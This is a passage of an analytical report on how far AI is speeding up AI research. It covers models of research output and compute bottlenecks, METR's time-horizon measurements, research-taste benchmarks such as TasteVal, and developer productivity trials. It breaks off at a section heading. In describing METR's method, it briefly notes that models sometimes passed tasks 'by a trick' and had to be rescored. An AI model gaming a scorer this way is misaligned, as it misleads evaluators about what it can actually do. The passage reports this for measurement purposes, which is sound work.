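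However, if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, then useful output rose only $8/(1.5 \times 2) \approx 2.7$ times and the uplift is about 1.6. Counting lines probably can't narrow the uplift further than a range of 1.5 to 3.

### From labour to research output

Faster researchers still have to share the company's chips. The simplest way to combine the two is the Cobb–Douglas form, of which the earlier formula for software progress is an example:

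$$R = L^{a}\, C^{1-a}$$

$R$ is research output (the pace at which a company improves its methods), $L$ and $C$ are research labour and experiment compute as before, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 0.5, ten times as much labour gives $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the output. Kwa cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that $a$ is roughly 0.55, in which case a labour uplift of 2.8 times gives about 1.8 times the output. This could explain why Anthropic described its overall speed-up in April 2026 as well short of a doubling even though its staff were producing several times as much code.

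In the Cobb–Douglas form more labour always helps, however scarce the chips. The form with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, is more general:

$$R = \left[(1-\gamma)\,L^{\rho} + \gamma\, C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ measures how well labour and compute replace each other. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, this becomes Cobb–Douglas. Below 1 there is a ceiling, because the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows and output can't exceed $\gamma^{1/\rho}$ times its starting level. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, the effect of more labour is:

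| $\sigma$ | $\rho$ | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 6× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 10× | None |

Some argue that compute will be the bottleneck because researchers must test their ideas by experiment. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the human researchers interviewed about a future with abundant AI researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Sceptics use data from other industries to estimate the size of this constraint. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Applied to AI research, that figure would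 cap progress at roughly 6 times its present pace, even with unlimited AI researchers.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the fullest reply. It argues that estimates from other industries come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation. These estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI could supply smarter and faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would go 6 times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

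Research also needs experiments, and a company can get more of them out of the same chips by making its methods more efficient, stopping hopeless runs early or choosing better questions. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for research taste, treats taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so better judgement can partly substitute for extra chips. By its definition, a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware.

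A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to full size count, and that the compute these need doesn't fall, because full size keeps growing. Forethought replies that the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but methods kept improving. This is a good reply to the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. It is less effective against the evidence in Josephson's paper. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

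In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a vast number of fast AI researchers to make much more. A related problem is that the CES ceiling depends on the starting point. Applied to a company with today's chips and a single slow employee, the manufacturing estimate would imply that no number of brilliant researchers could make it more than 6 times as fast, which is absurd. A sceptic would have to explain why the same ceiling is realistic for today's companies. They could say that the companies have already hired enough people to keep their chips busy, but they would need evidence for this.

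Forethought guesses that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the ceiling makes little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. As the table shows, ten times as much labour gives an output of 2.8 when $\rho$ is −0.2 and 3.2 when it is 0. A moderate bottleneck would therefore be hard to distinguish from no bottleneck at the modest uplifts of 2026.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from how AI companies spend their money. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per person, compute is probably a good substitute for labour. Data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations, gave an elasticity of 2.58. If that is right, limited compute does not put a ceiling on how much faster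 research can go.

Counting near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used for training, lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The data therefore support either a software-only intelligence explosion or an almost complete bottleneck, depending on whether the input that matters is raw compute or the number of near-full-size experiments.

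Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company. A constant error in that fraction would not matter, but the assumption also fixes the number of near-full-size experiments for the whole decade, and the second estimate is about that number. The first estimate is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, it dropped to 0.89, just below the level at which a ceiling appears.

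Later work hasn't settled the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They doubt that anyone knows the form of the function combining people, AI and compute, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

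Experiments inside companies could help, as Ho and Whitfill had already argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. Their guesses may be poor, but they would at least be about AI research rather than factories.

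### From research output to capabilities

Research improves methods, but models also get better because companies train them with more compute. Suppose methods supply a share $w$ of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If methods start to advance $m$ times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of $wm + (1-w)$. Doubling progress means setting this equal to 2, which gives

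$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{w}$$

If methods supply half of progress, they have to advance 3 times as fast to reach Anthropic's threshold, as in the company's own illustration. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates in which methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year while training compute grows 4 to 5 times. On a logarithmic scale, these rates imply that methods supply about 40% to 60% of the growth in effective compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes 50%. The range should be wider, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that methods become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

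Methods and compute are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Epoch AI describes work by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. An old invention of this kind yields larger gains as compute grows, which looks like a series of new inventions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that because methods and compute grew together, an estimate may credit methods with gains that only rising compute made possible. If so, the true $w$ is lower, and methods would have to speed up even more to double progress.

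In November 2026, Cotra worked backwards through the whole chain, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Doubling progress through methods alone requires methods to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift must be the square of the methods speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raised the estimate to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find.

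Ideas get harder to find in most fields. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Economists often describe this with an equation that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also applies to AI. With $A$ for the efficiency of methods and $R$ for research effort, it is

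$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (not the share of time spent coding), and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, so effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the only kind of effort that matters. This is the extreme version of the bottleneck, in which no labour uplift could speed up progress.

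Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips supplied the growth in research effort. When AI speeds up research, a company uses up the easy ideas sooner but doesn't hire any faster, so AI's uplift has to keep rising for progress to stay at double speed. Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, which fits the rough calibration in Cunningham and colleagues, where research effort and the efficiency of methods each triple every year. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, methods are about 1.5 times as efficient as they would have been on the old trend, and keeping up the pace takes 1.5 times the effort. Under the square-root rule, labour uplift would have to rise from 6 to about 14 over those three months. It would have to rise from 4 to 7 if methods advanced at twice the old pace, and from 9 to 27 if they advanced at three times the old pace.

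Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore moderate, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. It roughly matches the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but this is weak confirmation because these ranges are so wide. A tenfold uplift is worth much more than ten times as many people, because a large team has to divide up and coordinate its work.

The answer depends most on the labour exponent $a$. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026 after Anthropic reported that figure from a staff survey about its Mythos Preview model, uses 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour uplift needed to double progress at the outset, before ideas get harder to find:

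| Share of progress from methods | $a = 0.7$ | $a = 0.55$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 3.7× | 5.3× | 6.3× | 21× |
| One half | 4.8× | 7.4× | 9× | 39× |
| 40% | 6.0× | 9.8× | 12× | 65× |

Redwood Research assumes that methods supply two thirds of progress and calculates that a doubling would take an uplift of 5.3. It reports that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic estimated in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which is about 40 if its survey figure of 4 is used. Redwood Research reasonably doubts this estimate and criticises Anthropic for not publishing the model behind it. But 40 is close to the table's value when methods supply half of progress and the labour exponent is 0.3, which Redwood Research doesn't rule out.

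A compute bottleneck would raise the required uplift further. If methods have to advance 3 times as fast and labour and compute have equal weight, the required uplift is 9 with the Cobb–Douglas form, 12 when $\rho$ is −0.2, and 22 when it is −0.4. At −1, no uplift is enough, because output can at most double. So if AI's help to researchers has doubled Anthropic's progress, the strongest versions of the bottleneck are doubtful.

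Extra chips would instead lower the uplift. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it, the uplift would fall from 9 to 4.5. If AI caused only half of the extra speed, so that AI alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, methods would need to improve only twice as fast and the uplift would be 4. Cotra's conclusion that researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two holds under most of these changes, but the figure of 10 doesn't.

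### Small steps and deep ideas

All of these formulas treat research labour as uniform. But AI might be much better at small improvements than at deep ideas, and its contribution would then depend on how much progress small improvements bring. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers some evidence. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as they can on eight chips. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each record builds on the code of earlier ones, so the history shows where the gains came from.

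Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) rated the depth of the idea behind each record with the help of Claude Code. Shallow steps included upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting, while moderate steps required some expertise. Deep steps were novel ideas or surprising uses of ideas from elsewhere, and breakthroughs were new research that others adopted widely, such as the Muon optimiser.

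Shallow and moderate steps together produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of a total of 31-fold. Because speed-ups multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record's 30% gain came mainly from switching to a newly released library for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other.

This is weaker support than it first appears for expecting a lot from AI that can only make small improvements, because a step can be shallow for the person who takes it and still depend on deep work by someone else. METR also recorded where the ideas came from. Imported techniques brought a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work brought 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest brought only 1.6-fold. Much of the early progress was catching up with published research. Inventions then rose from one of the first 20 records to a third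 of the later ones, as one would expect once the easy imports had run out. A company at the frontier has fewer outside discoveries to import.

AI agents share credit with human partners for four records from late 2025 and early 2026. METR rated none of them as deep, but they looked much like recent human records, and four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The records don't show how much the human partners steered the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. In a later note, METR (2026) adds that reports of such achievements are biased towards successes and are hard to compare with human effort.

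Small improvements may also matter less in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at frontier scale has risen 20,000-fold, mostly because of the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They extrapolated from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller than a frontier run, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the result suggests that a contest with a tiny model could miss the most important ideas.

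Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, probably those where checking whether a change worked takes few resources. This could produce a burst of progress that later fades. If two processes each make up half the cost of training and AI makes one of them 10 times cheaper, training becomes about 1.8 times cheaper, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Further improvements to that process alone can make training at most 2 times cheaper than it was originally. Some parts also have hard limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical efficiency can get at most twice as fast, however many AI agents work on it.

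## Testing what AI can do on research tasks

AI can speed up research only if it can do some of the work, so tests of its ability on research tasks can indicate a possible acceleration. They are the earliest indicator because an evaluator can run them within weeks of getting access to a model. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. This is much narrower than a measure of whether AI can replace knowledge workers, but according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people constantly repost METR's chart of time horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of them.

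### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on most benchmarks are hard to interpret. If a model's score rises from 60% to 70%, it isn't obvious what the model can now do in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the time horizon, which uses hours of human work to express how difficult tasks are.

METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. The set it used for much of 2026 had 228 tasks, some as short as looking up a fact, others as long as training a classifier or much longer. METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the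 geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the task's length is 2 hours, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.

Next, METR runs a model on the same tasks, six times each. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a passing score by a trick, and rescore them. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

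$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds and $t$ is the human time. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls each time the task gets twice as long. The left side is zero when $p$ is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

Suppose that a model's results give $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, with $t$ in minutes. The curve then predicts:

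| Human time | $\log_2 t$ | $7 - \log_2 t$ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1 | 27% |
| 512 minutes | 9 | −2 | 12% |

This model's 50% time horizon is 128 minutes. Its 80% time horizon, which METR finds from the same curve, is only about 49 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the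 rest.

### A shorter doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart that METR replaced in November 2026. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, compared with about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

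| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best model in the original paper | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

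On the old trend, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026. Reaching 27 hours instead implies that the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months on average.

The individual figures are much less reliable than the trend. People often quote Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to the minute, as 4 hours and 50 minutes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. But if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models should have reached roughly 70 hours by November. The old tasks probably gave Opus 4.6 too high a figure, and its wide interval allowed for a lower one. Even at the time, Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, and pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few very long tasks and had often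 guessed how long people would need for them.

### How far to trust the numbers

Much of the uncertainty comes from the measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR usually has about four human attempts per task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, in some cases because too few people had succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

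However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the horizons are too high by the same factor, their growth rate is still right. It would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. For instance, METR may have had stronger people attempt its hardest tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the true trend would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

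Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chart therefore exaggerates the progress of models like GPT-4 and its immediate successors, whose horizons were growing through that range. This doesn't explain the recent acceleration, which took place at longer horizons, where the relationship is close to a straight line. If anything, correcting the early progress makes the acceleration look larger.

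METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. To locate the 50% point, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set with more long tasks, but even this contained relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. When a model passes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and a few results on long tasks can shift the crossing by many hours. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR said in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

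METR's November update added longer tasks, but these are expensive to calibrate by timing people. At $119 an hour, a rate another benchmark used for its experts, four attempts at a single 27-hour task would cost about $13,000 in wages, and some would fail. A task that takes a working month would cost about six times as much. By the time METR had finished timing people, the task might be too easy to measure newer models.

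The usual objection to the time horizon is that its tasks are too tidy. Most real work involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge that builds up over months in a job. METR agrees, and compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. It says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 8 hours of an experienced employee's work. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

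Critics also object that nearly all of the tasks come from software and related fields. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and that it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The concentration on software matters less for AI R&D than it would for a field like law, because so much of AI R&D is programming. But it leaves out the parts of research that AI has done worst at.

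A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, because a model that fails half the time needs supervision. METR also reports horizons at 80%, which are shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It has a good practical reason for not reporting them at 99%, since that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The horizon at which a model could work unsupervised therefore remains largely unknown.

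Hard-to-score work is probably the most serious obstacle to measuring further progress. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the skills that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train, and a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate what models can do. METR has started to include tasks that depend on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Human graders are slow, and they can disagree about what is good.

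### Tests of research skill

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with people who do AI research. It has seven open-ended engineering tasks, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. When agents and experts both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. When both had eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and when both had 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick improvements but gained less than people from extra time. METR later used tasks from RE-Bench in its time horizon measurements. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

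Anthropic has given successive Claude models the same optimisation task, which is to make code that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is striking progress at optimisation, but the starting code had much more room for improvement than the code a leading company uses for its largest training runs, which its engineers have already spent years speeding up.

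*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn released in October 2026, tests whether models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In one task, the tested model gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. It has to select 500 million of them to train a very small language model, which should then predict good text in all nine languages as well as possible. The tested model can try many approaches, such as filtering more strictly, repeating the scarce Zulu text or changing the order of the documents.

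The model only describes the experiments to run, so that its research taste can be measured separately from its programming skill. The same coding agent carries out the experiments for every model and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work within the same limits, at least two per task, and used the experts' best attempt on each task as the baseline.

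Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, so it could typically match the best expert with less than half the computation. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between the eight tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, measured as improvement over a naive solution, kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a break. The two findings are compatible because research has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours of computation and 1.0 after 40. If a model's score after 40 hours rises from 0.9 to 1.0, its result improves by only 11%, but its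 efficiency relative to the expert rises fourfold, from a quarter to 1. Efficiency is the right measure for estimating how much research a company can get from its chips, while the slower trend in quality is the right measure of how much better the research itself is getting.

The models' experiments weren't very original. Another AI model compared 540 of their submissions with the published literature and found none with a new component. Most of the better ones combined known techniques. But none of the human experts' submissions had a new component either, so this is weak evidence that AI can't invent anything. Invention may not be worthwhile in forty hours of work on a well-defined problem.

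In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, whereas the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. However, Claude Fable 5.1 still improved its solution after 30 hours of computation in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5, so the difficulty agents had with longer budgets in RE-Bench has become less severe.

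Every task in TasteVal comes with a clear score, which researchers at the frontier usually don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore rewrote four tasks to hide how the score worked. Two Claude models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual efficiency. The drops aren't statistically significant with so few tasks, but they fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work. Both models lost about the same proportion, so the results give no reason to think that models improve more slowly on messy tasks, only that they start from a lower level.

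TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to this. It showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. The researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would turn out well.

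Claude did better when Anthropic compared its suggestions with researchers' actual next steps, at least where the researcher had been about to take a detour. But the judge could see the results of the researcher's choice, whereas nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, so any flaws in it had no chance to show up.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI's staff and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's capability index.

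On Epoch AI's research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having models check each other's work might not reveal these weaknesses. Epoch AI studies the AI industry rather than building frontier models, and it judged the work by its own standards. Even so, this is some of the best evidence on how models handle complete pieces of work, because Epoch AI needed the work anyway and knew what a good result looked like.

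### From a high score to faster research

A high score on these tests shows that a model has an ability that could speed up research. Whether it does depends partly on whether the ability carries over to real projects. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a direct check of this on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of tasks from SWE-bench. Maintainers of the software reviewed fixes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected about half of them. Counting every pass as finished work would therefore have greatly overestimated what the agents contributed, at least when they had no further instructions or human feedback.

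OpenAI has found a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

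These ratios probably overstate the problem with METR's measurements. Naam estimated the horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so an error in that conversion would also show up as a gap. METR also already expected horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether this will continue, but if it does for another year or so, a doubling time of 3.6 months will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is becoming useful to researchers.

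Even an ability that carries over completely may have a modest effect on progress. Suppose a company let Opus 5.5 choose all its experiments and got the full 2.3-fold gain in efficiency from TasteVal, which would be like having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. Tadepalli's formula gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.45, so methods would improve $2.3^{0.45} \approx 1.45$ times as fast. If improved methods account for half of all progress, the company's overall progress would be $0.5 \times 1.45 + 0.5 \approx 1.23$ times as fast. This estimate leaves out any gain from having more and cheaper research labour, which could be larger. It also assumes that the company's researchers are only as good as the experts in the test.

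AI can also speed up research despite a low score. Epoch AI and METR gave the models whole tasks to do alone, while researchers can give AI the parts it does well and correct what it gets wrong. A draft analysis that falls short of Epoch AI's standard might still save a researcher an afternoon, though fixing it might take just as long.

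## Measuring how much faster AI makes developers and researchers

Researchers have used three methods to measure how much time AI saves people. In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a large and consistent difference in speed is probably due to AI. In a survey, workers estimate how much AI helps them. Output records, such as a company's log of changes to its code, show how much people produced before and after they started using AI. The results range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold gain at Anthropic in late 2026, partly because models improved and partly because the methods measure different things.

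### METR's 2025 trial

Early trials of AI coding tools found moderate gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers randomly chosen to get a tool that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. However, people can also finish more tasks by splitting their work into smaller ones. Laboratory trials avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, but the tasks tend to be artificial. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembled a lot of the code the model had seen in training.

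Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in a trial at METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

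When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each job took, including changes that reviewers asked for. They had defined the jobs before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting work into smaller jobs with AI couldn't make them seem faster.

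The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder jobs in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. For a job that took an hour without AI, the developers believed AI had reduced the time to 48 minutes, but it had increased the time to about 71. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

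The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long jobs took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long jobs from short ones. But people don't do the same job both with and without AI, so they have little chance to learn how much difference AI makes.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including developers' overoptimism about AI, the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

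These results don't show that AI slowed developers in general, even at the time, and Becker and colleagues warned against reading them that way. The models tested are also long out of date. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured still matters, because most later estimates depend on what people believe. But it comes from 16 people, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before, so 1.5 isn't a reliable correction for every survey.

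### Why the follow-up failed

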